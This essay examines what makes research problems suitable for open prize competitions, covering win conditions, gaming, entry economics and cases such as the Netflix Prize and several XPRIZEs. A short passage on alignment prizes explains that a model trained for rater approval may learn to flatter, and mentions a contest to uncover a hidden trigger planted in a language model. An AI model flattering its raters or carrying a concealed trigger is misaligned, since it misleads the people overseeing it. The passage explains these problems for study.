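# What makes a research problem winnable by open prize competition

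## What is an open research prize, and what must its win condition do?

An open research prize, technically called an inducement prize, is money that a sponsor promises to whoever reaches a stated goal, whatever their credentials or method. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and in 1919 the New York businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, distinguishes such offers from recognition prizes like the Nobel, which honour work already done.

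Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes itself, says sponsors' interest in prizes declined in the early 20th century, largely because of the patent system and the growth of research grants. Aviation was an exception, with newspapers, governments and rich individuals offering dozens of flying prizes before the Second World War. Interest began to revive in the 1990s, and in 2010 the US Congress gave every federal agency the authority to offer prizes.

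Every inducement prize needs a win condition, the published rule that decides whether an entry has won. It also needs a verifier to apply that rule, which can be a program, a proof checker, a physical test or a panel of judges. Some win conditions set an absolute goal, and others reward the best entry received by a deadline. The Loebner Prize for conversational computers did both. Its founder pledged $100,000 for the first machine whose answers were indistinguishable from a person's, and paid $2,000 every year for the most humanlike entry, even if that entry was poor. A best-entry contest can therefore produce a winner even in a year without useful progress.

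### Prizes, grants and promises to buy

A grant funder chooses a researcher from the proposals it receives, pays before the work is done, and bears the loss if the project fails. A prize sponsor chooses no one in advance and pays only for success, so entrants have to find their own money until they win. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) describes several consequences, which it offers as hypotheses because there was little evidence to go on. Entrants need not prove beforehand that they can succeed, or account for how they spend public funds, so a prize should attract more individuals, informal teams and companies than a grant programme does, and perhaps fewer universities. Rival teams are likely to keep their results to themselves during the contest, whereas a grant-maker can insist on sharing. The Council also thought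 prizes were less suited than grants to building basic scientific understanding, and warned that for many topics it may be hard to find winning conditions that make a sensible contest.

A sponsor can combine a prize with grants. John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the longitude problem with an accurate marine chronometer, lived for years on research grants from the Board of Longitude, which administered the prize.

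An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that manufacturers do not yet make in sufficient quantity. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, review the main example, a $1.5 billion fund that five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged in 2007 for pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, supervised the scheme and explains its rules in *how it works*. An independent committee checks that a vaccine meets a published specification. The manufacturer then commits to supply it for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and receives a share of the fund in proportion to the quantity it promises. A firm offering 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the 200 million target, is entitled to $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on roughly a fifth of its doses.

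The countries that receive the vaccine pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues regard these copayments as a market test that keeps donors from spending money on a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. They consider the test most useful when the product is still far off. An ordinary prize has no such safeguard, because the sponsor makes a single payment when an entrant meets the win condition, whether or not anyone uses the result. Sponsors have occasionally added a similar test. In 1992, 24 American utilities pooled $30 million for an energy-saving refrigerator and tied part of the payment to each unit sold. Whirlpool won, but energy prices fell, no large market appeared, and the company eventually dropped the model.

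### The life of a prize

In October 2006, Netflix, then a film-rental company, opened a contest to improve the recommendations it gave customers. Its existing program, Cinematch, predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give a film, and Netflix (2006) promised $1 million for predictions at least 10% more accurate than Cinematch's.

To make "more accurate" exact, the company released more than 100 million past ratings for entrants to learn from and held back the answers to another 2.8 million. Entrants had to predict the missing ratings. The measure was the root mean squared error:

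RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ the real one and n the number of ratings. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight. Cinematch's error on the data used to decide the winner was 0.9525, so the threshold an entry had to reach was 90% of that, or 0.8572.

Next, potential entrants decided whether to compete. Almost anyone could enter for free, except Netflix's staff and residents of a few places. The prize money was only part of the attraction.

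Judging had two stages. First, a program scored each submission on two secret subsets of the withheld ratings, called "quiz" and "test". It published the quiz score but withheld the test score, which alone decided who qualified. Once a team's quiz score passed the threshold, all teams had 30 days to submit something better. In the second stage, the leading team had a week to hand over its source code and a written description, and a panel checked whether the code could reasonably have produced the team's predictions. The panel was not asked to judge whether the method was elegant, or even useful to Netflix. The company reserved the right to run further assessments, but under its rules these could not affect who qualified.

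Finally, in return for the prize money, the winners had to give Netflix a non-exclusive licence to their method and let it publish their description of the method, though not their code. Netflix (2009) announced the award that September, after almost three years and submissions from more than 40,000 teams.

The company had thus made its hardest judgements before anyone entered. The longitude prize shows what can happen when a sponsor makes them afterwards. Parliament had asked for a method that was "practical and useful", and the Board of Longitude had to decide what that meant. Sources still disagree about whether anyone won. According to Windham, the Board never gave Harrison the prize money, despite successful trials at sea, because astronomers who favoured a rival method had come to dominate it. However, AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists the prize as awarded to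 Harrison.

### Four requirements

The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) records two checklists from a 2019 workshop that prize organizers use to decide when to run a prize. Nesta, a British innovation body, looks for a clear goal, a benefit from opening the problem to newcomers, real motivation for innovators, faster progress and a product that can survive commercially afterwards. The European Commission looks for a topic that is easy to communicate, achievable in reasonable time, open to many approaches and specific enough for judges to verify results against objective standards. Both lists are sensible, but they don't cover an entrant who meets the win condition without doing the intended work, or mention paying for partial progress.

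Two imaginary prizes help show what a win condition has to do. One offers $10,000 for a program that sorts a million numbers into ascending order on a named computer in half the time the best existing program takes. The other offers $10,000 for the best theory of history.

A verifier must be able to recognise a win with a reasonable amount of work. For the sorting prize this is easy, and much easier than winning. A standard sorting program makes roughly 20 million comparisons to sort a million numbers (n log₂ n, where n is one million). To check that the output is in order, the verifier compares each number with the next, which takes just under a million comparisons. The verifier also confirms that the output contains the same numbers as the input and checks the running time. By contrast, a theory of history may run to 600 pages. Competent judges would need weeks to assess each entry, and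 they might still disagree in ways that more reading wouldn't resolve.

The condition must also be hard to game, that is, to satisfy without doing what the sponsor meant it to measure. If the sorting sponsor publishes the test lists in advance, an entrant can sort them beforehand and submit a program that prints the stored answers almost instantly. If the verifier checks only that the output ascends, a program that ignores its input and counts from one to a million will pass. The sponsor can prevent both by using fresh random lists and checking that the output contains the same items as the input, but only after thinking of these exploits. In the history contest, an entrant can study the judges, cite their books and argue for a theory they already half believe, and it is hard to say how much of this is gaming rather than persuasion.

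Sponsors of long problems must decide whether to give partial credit, which is payment for progress short of the full goal. Without it, a team that gets nine-tenths of the way earns nothing and may have no reason to tell anyone how it got there. The sorting sponsor has a natural scale and could pay $2,000 for each tenth cut from the running time. Similarly, Netflix offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for a further 1% reduction in error, and a 1998 contest for cheap rockets offered $250,000 for reaching 200 kilometres and $50,000 for a "near miss" above 120. A correct theory of history has no such scale, because nobody knows what half of one looks like. A panel could rank the entries and pay the top three, but the ranking wouldn't show how far the best entry was from the goal.

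Finally, meeting the win condition must deliver what the sponsor wanted. Most sponsors care about something they cannot measure directly, so they write the rule around a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. If the sorting sponsor wants faster handling of customer records, speed on random numbers is a proxy, and perhaps a poor one, because real records often arrive nearly in order and the winning program may be slow on those. Windham similarly notes that Charles Lindbergh's flight, which won Orteig's prize in 1927, was a great technical feat but did not prove that anyone could make money carrying passengers or mail across the Atlantic.

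These requirements conflict. The history sponsor could make the contest checkable by paying whoever best predicts the next ten years of elections and wars. A program could score the entries, so nobody could win by flattering a judge. But the winner would probably be a good statistician with no theory of history. Sponsors of hard problems often have to accept a proxy for their aim to get a contest they can check, and how well this works depends on how closely the proxy follows the aim.

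### Five cases

The Netflix Prize is the best documented modern example. In 1996, the X Prize Foundation announced its first prize, the Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight.

The Vesuvius Challenge pays for ways to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of 79 AD turned to charcoal. Unrolling the scrolls would destroy them, so entrants work from scans. In June 2026 the organisers announced the first complete reading of a scroll (Vesuvius Challenge, *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time*, 2026). They also pay for smaller steps. After a review of 25 submissions, they awarded $50,000 for the first letters from another scroll (Henderson and Nicolardi, *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, 2026).

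The ARC Prize pays for programs that solve unfamiliar kinds of visual puzzles, which its founders treat as a sign of general reasoning. None of the 1,430 teams won the Grand Prize in the first year (ARC Prize, 2024), and none of the 1,455 teams won it in the second (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams then passed the threshold in the results of December 2026. The competition offered a total of $2 million across three tracks that year (ARC Prize, 2026).

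The fifth case is a loose group of prizes for research on AI alignment.

| Case | Sponsor's aim | Win condition | Verifier | Purse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | Better film recommendations | 10% lower prediction error on withheld ratings | Scoring program, then judges who inspect the code | $1 million, plus $50,000 Progress Prizes | Won in 2009 |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996–2004 | Low-cost private spaceflight | Fly a craft able to carry three people to 100 km, twice within two weeks | Physical test | $10 million | Won in 2004 |
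| Vesuvius Challenge, from 2023 | Read the scrolls without opening them | Recover legible text from scans | Expert reviewers | Grand Prize awards of $700,000, $100,000 and $50,000, plus smaller prizes | First word in 2023, first whole scroll in 2026 |
| ARC Prize, 2024–2026 | New ideas and open-source progress towards general AI | 85% on hidden puzzles | Scoring program | $2 million in 2026, all tracks | Threshold passed in 2026 |
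| Alignment prizes | AI systems that reliably do what people intend | Varies, from a persuasive proposal to finding a behaviour hidden in a model | Mostly panels of judges | Varies | Alignment as a whole still unsolved |

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as the approval of human raters, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The measure is a proxy for what developers want, and a system can learn to score well in ways they never wanted. For instance, a model trained for approval may learn to flatter because raters like flattery. This problem gets worse as people give such systems longer tasks and check less of the work.

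Funders have wanted prizes for alignment for much the same reasons as Parliament wanted one for longitude. Nobody can say which approach will succeed or who will find it, so it is hard to decide where grants should go, whereas a prize pays only for work that has met its goal. A famous prize might also attract mathematicians and security specialists who would never apply for a safety grant. But the win condition is hard to write, because nobody has a test that would show a powerful AI system to be aligned. A panel asked to certify that someone had solved alignment would be about as badly placed as the judges of the theory of history. Some smaller parts of the problem look closer to sorting. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a language model. The organisers had put the trigger there themselves,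 so they could check answers against it.

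## Which problems gain from being opened to everyone?

A sponsor can write an excellent win condition and still get nothing if nobody suitable tries to meet it. An open prize lets people decide for themselves whether to try. This works much better for some problems than choosing and paying one good researcher, but for others it spreads effort so thinly that no one does the job properly.

### The decision to enter

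A team thinking of entering can compare what it expects to gain with what the attempt will cost. Entry is worthwhile if

p × V + R > c

where p is the team's chance of winning, V the purse and c the cost of the attempt in money and time. R is the value of everything else the team gets from taking part, such as reputation, practice or an invention it can sell.

If 200 equally good teams compete for a $1 million purse and someone is certain to win, each team has a 1 in 200 chance, so the purse is worth an average of $5,000 to each. If there is only an even chance that anyone will reach the goal, that falls to $2,500.

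The same calculation roughly predicts how many teams will enter. If someone is sure to win, and an attempt costs $5,000 and brings no other benefit, a 201st team would expect to lose money, so entry should stop at about 200. At $100,000 an attempt, it should stop at 10. If the $5,000 attempt also gives each team $4,000 worth of experience and publicity, the purse has to cover only $1,000 per team, so it can support 1,000 teams. A sponsor who wants a bigger field can raise the purse, but it may be cheaper to reduce the cost of an attempt or make participation more useful to the losers.

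Real contests often pay badly by this measure. InnoCentive is an online marketplace, launched in 2001, where companies post research problems and offer cash for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems. The average award was $29,689, the companies found a satisfactory solution to 49 of the problems, and the average problem attracted about ten submissions. On those averages, the expected payout per submission was roughly $900. Solvers who answered a survey, 65% of whom had doctorates, had spent a mean of 43 hours on their submissions, for an expected payout of about $21 an hour.

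Lakhani told Xconomy (2009) that contests shouldn't really work from an economist's point of view, because most competitors spend far more than they can win back. He thought they entered anyway for status, for fun, and for the chance to test themselves and learn from rivals. The sponsor benefits because it gets many attempts and pays for one success. The benefit to everyone else is less clear, since the losers may have duplicated one another's work.

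### The best of many attempts

A sponsor who needs one solution cares about the best entry and can ignore the rest. Suppose that the quality of entries follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each entry is an independent draw from it. The expected quality of the best of n entries is then

μ + eₙσ

where eₙ is about 1.5 for 10 entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the field adds less than the one before.

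How much a crowd helps depends heavily on how widely the entries vary in quality. If entries average 50 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 should score about 55, a small gain for the work of judging them all. With a standard deviation of 20, the best of 100 should score about 100. Routine work tends to resemble the first case. Problems that nobody knows how to approach are more like the second, because most attempts fail and a few do very well.

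By the same numbers, if the sponsor can identify a researcher whose work is usually two standard deviations better than the average entrant's, hiring that person beats a contest with 10 entries but loses to one with 100. The case for a contest is therefore weaker when the sponsor already knows who is good. Lakhani told Xconomy that companies commissioning software often cannot tell in advance who will have the best answer.

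A prize with a fixed threshold succeeds if at least one entry reaches it. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of n entries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 entries, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Teams that use the same textbook method will tend to succeed or fail together, so they are much less valuable than the same number of teams with different ideas. If three-quarters of the variance in quality comes from something all the entrants share, the crowd's expected advantage halves, and the best of 100 is expected to be only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

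### The cost of a crowd

Extra rivals also give each team less reason to try hard. In a simple model, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. With n equal teams competing for a purse V, each does best by spending

V(n − 1)/n²

For a $1 million prize, each team would spend $250,000 if there were two teams, $90,000 if there were ten, and just under $5,000 if there were 200. Total spending would rise from $500,000 to nearly $1 million, but none of the 200 teams would spend enough to hire anyone for long. If the problem needs a year of sustained work by a small group, 200 teams could be worse than ten.

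Economists worked out versions of this argument in the 1990s and mostly recommended limiting entry. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) cites Taylor (1995) and Fullerton and McAfee (1999), whose model put the ideal number of competitors at two. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) weighed the discouraging effect of more competitors against the benefit of more attempts, and found that open entry is better in some conditions and restricted entry in others. They also argued that every solver works less as the field grows. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in that part of the theory and shows that some of the most expert solvers may work harder, because a larger field probably contains a stronger rival they have to beat.

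Boudreau and colleagues used records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, to see which effect is larger. TopCoder's regular competitions gave entrants 75 minutes to solve three problems, which a program scored for correctness and speed. The company divided the hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who could see one another's progress and competed mainly against each other. Some people registered but never appeared, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors for reasons unrelated to the problem. The researchers compared 9,661 room results on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, adjusting for the skill of the people in each room.

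The problems also differed in how predictable their solutions were. About half belonged to a single category, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard method. The others combined several categories. One of these asked for the chance of a successful basket in a three-on-three basketball game and drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a correct program.

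| Effect of one extra rival, in points | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| One category | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several categories | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Extra rivals lowered the average score on both kinds of problem but slightly raised the best score on the less predictable ones. This pattern fits the theory well. However, the gain was less than 1% of a typical winning score, and nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. The effect of adding a sixteenth competitor to a 75-minute contest is weak evidence for the effect of adding a thousandth team to a three-year one. TopCoder entrants also can't respond to a crowd by working fewer hours or staying at home, while a team deciding whether to spend a year on a prize can.

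Money made little difference. Only about a third of the contests paid cash, and competition lowered average scores by a similar amount in paid and unpaid contests. TopCoder's executives told the researchers that people performed much the same with or without cash prizes. Entrants cared about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Facebook used in recruitment.

### Who solves the problem?

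The companies that posted problems on InnoCentive had usually tried to solve them in their own laboratories first, in some cases for years. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that posting a problem opened it to a network of up to 80,000 registered scientists. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of a problem and ten submitted something. Solvers succeeded on 30% of the problems, which is impressive given that the companies' own staff had failed to solve them, even if some companies had not tried very hard.

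Solved problems received 17 submissions on average, compared with 7 for unsolved ones. This could be because more attempts raise the chance of success, or because easier problems attract more people.

The study is better known for finding that outsiders were more likely to win. Solvers rated, from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay from their own field, and each additional point raised the chance of winning by about 3%. The researchers attribute this to specialists sharing their field's assumptions, while someone from another discipline brings a different way of looking at the problem. They mention a chemical engineering problem that a physicist solved with ideas from electromagnetism.

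The evidence that outsiders are more likely to win is weaker than its fame suggests. It comes from 320 survey responses, including 39 from winners. Solvers judged for themselves how far the problem was from their own field, and the winners already knew they had won. The result was only marginally significant, and it weakened further when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Companies whose own chemists had failed may also have been inclined to prefer an unfamiliar approach. It seems safer to conclude only that outsiders can win.

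The survey also found that nearly three-quarters of the winners had built wholly or partly on solutions that they or other people had already developed. An open call can succeed by finding someone who already has most of the answer but has never heard of the company that needs it. This takes less luck than inspiring a new discovery, but the sponsor still can't know whom to contact. Winners also reported working an average of 112 hours, compared with 33 for the losers.

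### Do prizes produce more invention?

The InnoCentive and TopCoder studies compare people and problems within contests, so they can't show whether a prize leads to inventions that would not otherwise have appeared. Economists have studied that question in 18th- and 19th-century Britain, where societies offered many prizes and patent records provided a separate count of inventions.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. The Society published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by harvesting fields with the reaping machines. Over the century, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the Society made 1,986 awards. Doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with 7% more entries, and offering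 one more medal was associated with 12% more.

The researchers also counted patents, because entries are not the same as inventions. If the Society offered prizes in areas that already excited inventors, patents would rise there even if the prizes had no effect. But between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed timetable, set without knowing where inventors would be busy. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. The researchers found no reliable effect on patents over the whole century.

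The cash prizes were worth only about a third of the price of one winning machine, so inventors can hardly have entered for the money. A medal from the Society was good advertising. Brunt and colleagues contrast this with the Ansari X Prize, whose 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for $10 million, and suggest that modern sponsors should rely more on prestige.

Some of the extra patents may have come from inventors who switched from other machinery, waited for the right year or decided to patent something they would have invented anyway. In the 2011 version of their paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found no sign that movement between categories explained the increase, but in the published version (2012) they concluded that redirected effort explained part of it.

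Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, gives a much less encouraging account of the Royal Society of Arts. Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered nearly 6,000 prizes but paid only about a third as many. Its committees were poor at identifying what industry needed. In 1795 they were still offering prizes for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning. Fields in which the Society gave medals later produced fewer patents than other fields, and most of the famous inventors of the Industrial Revolution never won its prizes.

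Khan's explanation is that inventors took their best inventions elsewhere. The Society refused prizes for patented inventions and made winners give up the right to a patent. John Morris, a Greenwich carpenter, won 20 guineas for an improvement to window shutters, then declined the money and took out a patent. Inventors with less saleable ideas had more reason to accept. In a sample of about 2,500 awards, only 15% were for inventions that could have been patented.

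In the entry calculation, the Society offered V only if the winner gave up much of R, so inventors with valuable inventions had the most to lose. Khan objects that the agricultural shows cannot settle whether prizes or patents work better, because inventors there could have both. That is fair, but it also suggests that her evidence counts most heavily against sponsors who demand exclusive rights. It counts less against Netflix, which asked only for a non-exclusive licence, and less still against prizes for work with little market value, such as reading a burnt scroll.

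None of these studies compares a prize with a grant of the same size for the same problem, though many sponsors must choose between the two. The historical studies rely on patents, so they miss unpatented advances. The modern ones cover small, well-specified tasks that a company had already judged suitable for a contest. The studies give reasonable grounds for thinking that contests attract effort and sometimes find unexpected solvers, but they don't show how often a million-dollar prize for a hard scientific problem will succeed.

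### Features of a suitable problem

Even so, the theory and the case histories agree fairly well that a problem benefits from open entry when the sponsor can't tell who will solve it. Among the TopCoder problems, standard tasks gained nothing from extra rivals, and a company with a standard task can usually find a competent contractor. Open entry makes more sense when specialists disagree about the approach, or when the most promising people have already tried and failed.

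An attempt should also cost little compared with the purse and whatever else the entrant gains. On InnoCentive, people who had read a problem were less likely to submit a solution if the company wanted a working demonstration rather than a written proposal. The difficulty was more extreme when the Royal Society of Arts offered a premium for ironmaking, because only the owners of large ironworks could have done the work, and a better process was worth far more to them than the prize. Computational problems usually cost much less to attempt, particularly now that AI agents can make many of the attempts.

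Entrants can attempt a problem at little expense only if the sponsor can share what they need. Netflix could give its ratings data to every team at almost no cost, and the Vesuvius Challenge can do the same with its scans. If the essential data are confidential, or the experiment needs a machine that only three laboratories own, only a few insiders can compete, and the sponsor would probably do better to approach them directly.

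Outsiders must also be able to understand the task. InnoCentive's staff worked with each company's scientists to write a statement of two or three pages that gave the criteria for success and didn't assume too much knowledge of the field. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider this essential to using an outside market. The company has to separate the problem from the rest of its research so that a stranger can work on it without knowing everything else the company knows. A chemist can look for a compound that stabilises an enzyme in alkaline conditions without learning why the company wants one. Writing two pages that would let a stranger decide what the company should research is much harder.

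## How hard should the target be?

A sponsor with a suitable problem still has to choose a threshold, and usually a deadline. Netflix required a 10% improvement and the ARC Prize required solving 85% of its hidden puzzles, but neither sponsor could know beforehand how long teams would need.

The choice depends on two probabilities. Let a be the chance that somebody reaches the goal by the deadline without a prize, and w the chance that somebody does so with one. If success is worth B to the sponsor and the purse is V, then, leaving aside the cost of running the contest, the prize is worth offering when

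(w − a) × B > w × V

Suppose success is worth $50 million and the purse is $10 million. A prize that raises the chance of success from 10% to 40% adds $15 million of expected benefit for an expected payment of $4 million. If the chance was already 90% and the prize raises it to 95%, the sponsor should expect to pay $9.5 million for $2.5 million of added benefit. If the target is impossible, the sponsor pays no prize, but the teams that attempt it lose whatever they spend.

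Sponsors can only guess whether a target would be met without a prize. Challenge Works admits that evidence on this is still emerging, partly because prizes differ too much to compare easily. Individual cases can still show how a target went wrong, and XPRIZE, formerly the X Prize Foundation, has made several different kinds of mistake in setting targets.

### The Ansari XPRIZE

In May 1996 the foundation's founder, Peter Diamandis, offered $10 million to the first team to fly a privately funded craft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. According to HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize*, the craft had to have room for three adults, each up to 188 centimetres tall and 90 kilograms, and return them unhurt. It then had to fly again with no more than 10% of its parts replaced, apart from fuel. The deadline was 1 January 2005.

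Most of these conditions had a commercial purpose. With three seats, the winning craft could carry paying passengers afterwards, and a quick second flight in the same craft would suggest that each extra trip cost little more than fuel and some servicing. The ban on government money kept out space agencies, which could have won without making spaceflight cheaper. The foundation chose 100 kilometres because it was above the 50 miles at which the US Air Force recognised astronauts, but low enough that a returning craft wouldn't need exotic heat shielding.

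A flight like this is easy to verify. Radar can measure the altitude, and judges can inspect the craft between flights without evaluating its design. The organisers relaxed one condition, letting teams fly a single pilot with ballast in place of the two passengers. That kept two people off a dangerous test flight without making the climb easier.

According to Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, the 26 teams in the Ansari X Prize came from seven countries. Scaled Composites, a Californian aircraft design company, won on 4 October 2004 with SpaceShipOne, using money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. SpaceShipOne cost about $30 million, three times the purse. The organisers had deliberately kept the purse fairly small, hoping to attract newcomers but not established aerospace companies. Some of the experts Kay cites recommend a purse of a quarter to a third of the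 expected development cost, assuming that publicity and later sales will make up the rest for entrants. The Ansari purse was at the top of that range, but a team without a billionaire backer might still have struggled to raise the other $20 million.

The flights showed that a private team could send people into space. Their effect on the industry is harder to establish. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology soon afterwards but did not fly its first commercial service until 2023, and that flight reached about 85 kilometres, below the altitude the prize required. XPRIZE credits the competition with starting a commercial space industry, which it values at both $469 billion and $496 billion on the same page, but neither figure measures the effect of the prize. XPRIZE also names SpaceX and Blue Origin among the companies that followed, though both existed before SpaceShipOne won. The publicity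 may well have made investors more willing to back such companies, but nobody has shown by how much.

The target also avoided much of the difficulty of reaching orbit. Lifting a kilogram to 100 kilometres takes about one megajoule. Putting it into a low orbit takes more than 30, nearly all of it to reach the sideways speed of almost eight kilometres a second that keeps a satellite from falling back, and a craft returning from orbit has to shed that energy as heat. Teams could therefore win without solving the problems that matter most to companies launching satellites or supplying space stations. This made the target sensible for a sponsor who wanted short tourist flights, but a sponsor who wanted a private space industry could get a winner and still have chosen the wrong target, because most of that industry did not take the suborbital route.

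### Too hard for the money

In September 2007, the foundation and Google offered a much harder prize. According to *Google Lunar X Prize competition ends without a winner* (2018), teams had to land a craft on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back specified images and data. The grand prize was $20 million, and smaller awards brought the total to $30 million. SpaceNews reported that the organisers extended the deadline several times, then ruled out any further extension. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five finalists would launch by 31 March, so the grand prize would expire.

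In its statement, XPRIZE blamed difficulties with fundraising, technology and regulation. The fundraising problem follows fairly directly from the prize's design, because a team has to pay for its rocket before launch but receives the purse only after landing. When seeking investors, a team with a one-in-five chance of winning could value the $20 million purse at only $4 million. By the rule of thumb in Kay's report, a $20 million purse suits a goal that costs $60 million to $80 million to reach, but only if entrants can find most of the money elsewhere.

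Many teams did find money. They and their parent companies raised more than $300 million from sponsors, governments and investors, including $90 million in a single investment round. Some of this presumably paid for business that had little to do with the contest. XPRIZE also paid teams more than $6 million for reaching milestones. It said that several teams were at last building flight-ready hardware and arranging launches. One more extension might have produced a winner, but the organisers had reason to doubt it after granting so many.

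Diamandis and his chief executive said that if every XPRIZE had a winner, the foundation would not be audacious enough. This is a reasonable policy for an organisation that runs many prizes, since it can accept some failures for a few large successes. However, the teams bear most of the loss when a prize fails, and an organisation could use the same argument to excuse almost any badly chosen target.

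The Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE, launched in 2012 with a $10 million purse, was too hard in a less obvious way. The organisers wanted a portable device, modelled on the medical scanner in *Star Trek*, that consumers could use to diagnose 13 conditions and monitor five vital signs. Each benchmark might look reasonable on its own, but a device with a 90% chance of meeting each of 13 independent diagnostic benchmarks has a 0.9¹³, or about 25%, chance of meeting them all. At 95% each, the chance is about a half. In practice the benchmarks are not independent, because one good sensor or program can help with several conditions, so the true odds would be somewhat better, though still a good deal worse than the odds on any single benchmark.

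No team met the full requirements. XPRIZE (2017) reports that 312 teams joined and two reached the final round of consumer testing. It paid $2.6 million to Final Frontier Medical Devices, a Pennsylvania team led by an emergency doctor and his brother, and $1 million to Dynamical Biomarkers Group from Taiwan. It also paid $1 million in milestone awards and $100,000 to another team, for a total of $4.7 million.

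Accounts differ on how close the finalists came. XPRIZE wrote that they had met a majority of the benchmarks for diagnostic accuracy. Diagnostics World News (2017) reported that they had nearly met the benchmarks, while Qualcomm (2017), whose foundation sponsored the prize, claimed that the finalists' combined efforts had exceeded them. XPRIZE ran the contest and had little reason to understate the result, so its account is probably the most reliable. XPRIZE now lists the prize as awarded, with a purse of $10 million, so anyone who looks it up today may miss the shortfall.

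A sponsor that can repeat a contest quickly loses less by aiming too high. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete an off-road course. None of the 15 finalists won. DARPA announced a second contest within months and doubled the prize, and a team from Stanford won it in October 2005. Teams could see how their vehicles failed in the desert, repair them and try again. No lunar team attempted a landing during the contest, and a failed attempt would have destroyed the spacecraft and used up a rocket.

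### Too easy, or overtaken by events

Diamandis has acknowledged that a prize can also fail because its target is too easy. These failures are hard to find in the records because such a target still produces a winner, a ceremony and a press release. The sponsor may never learn that the winning team would have done the same work without the money.

A target can also become too easy after the sponsor sets it. In 2006 the foundation announced the Archon Genomics XPRIZE. To win its $10 million, a team had to be first to sequence the genomes of 100 people within 10 days, at a cost of $10,000 or less per genome. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in a person's DNA. The foundation cancelled the prize seven years later. In HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*, Diamandis explained that companies could by then sequence a genome in a few days for less than $5,000, and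 that they had got there independently of the competition. In the terms of the earlier calculation, *a* had risen almost to *w*, so the purse would have bought very little.

His explanation leaves out much of what went wrong. *Tepid showing for genomics X prize* (2013), a *Nature* news story, reports that none of the original eight competitors could meet the 10-day limit. The foundation then spent two years redesigning the contest. In October 2011 it extended the limit to 30 days, but cut the maximum cost to $1,000 a genome and required DNA from 100 people aged 100 or more. Entrants also had to sequence 98% of each genome with no more than one error per million letters. By the May 2013 deadline, only the company Ion Torrent and George Church's laboratory at Harvard had registered.

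By Diamandis's figure of $5,000, the market had beaten the original 2006 price limit of $10,000, but the price was still five times the $1,000 limit in force when he cancelled the prize. XPRIZE now says the industry had already exceeded the benchmarks, but its list combines the old $10,000 limit with the newer 30-day limit.

Companies had less reason to pursue the "medical grade" accuracy XPRIZE wanted. *Tepid showing for genomics X prize* reports that an attempt would have cost much more than the purse. That had also been true of the Ansari XPRIZE, but a rocket flight attracts sponsors and spectators, while few members of the public could explain why an error rate of one per million letters mattered. In the entry calculation, c was larger than V, and R was too small to make up the difference.

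Judging was also difficult. A human genome has about three billion letters, so the limit allowed roughly 3,000 errors per person. To count them, the judges needed a more reliable reading of at least part of the same DNA, and XPRIZE had to commission its own protocol for assessing sequence quality. The protocol and the cell lines from the centenarians who had given blood remained after the prize ended.

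The genomics prize therefore suffered from at least two errors. Its price target became outdated, and its accuracy target was probably too hard for the money offered. A sponsor can guard against an outdated target by setting a short deadline, or by tying the threshold to the best performance available on the day of the contest. NASA tied the threshold this way in a prize for strong, light cables, requiring an entry to be 50% stronger than the best commercial cable of the same mass. To avoid asking too much for the money, the sponsor has to find out what an attempt would cost before announcing the purse.

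### When the target is a measurement

XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which awarded its grand prize in 2025, used measurement and judging instead of a single demonstration. Carbon removal can't be seen the way a flight's landing can, so a verifier has to estimate how much carbon dioxide a team has stored, then subtract the emissions from its machinery and transport and any gas likely to escape later.

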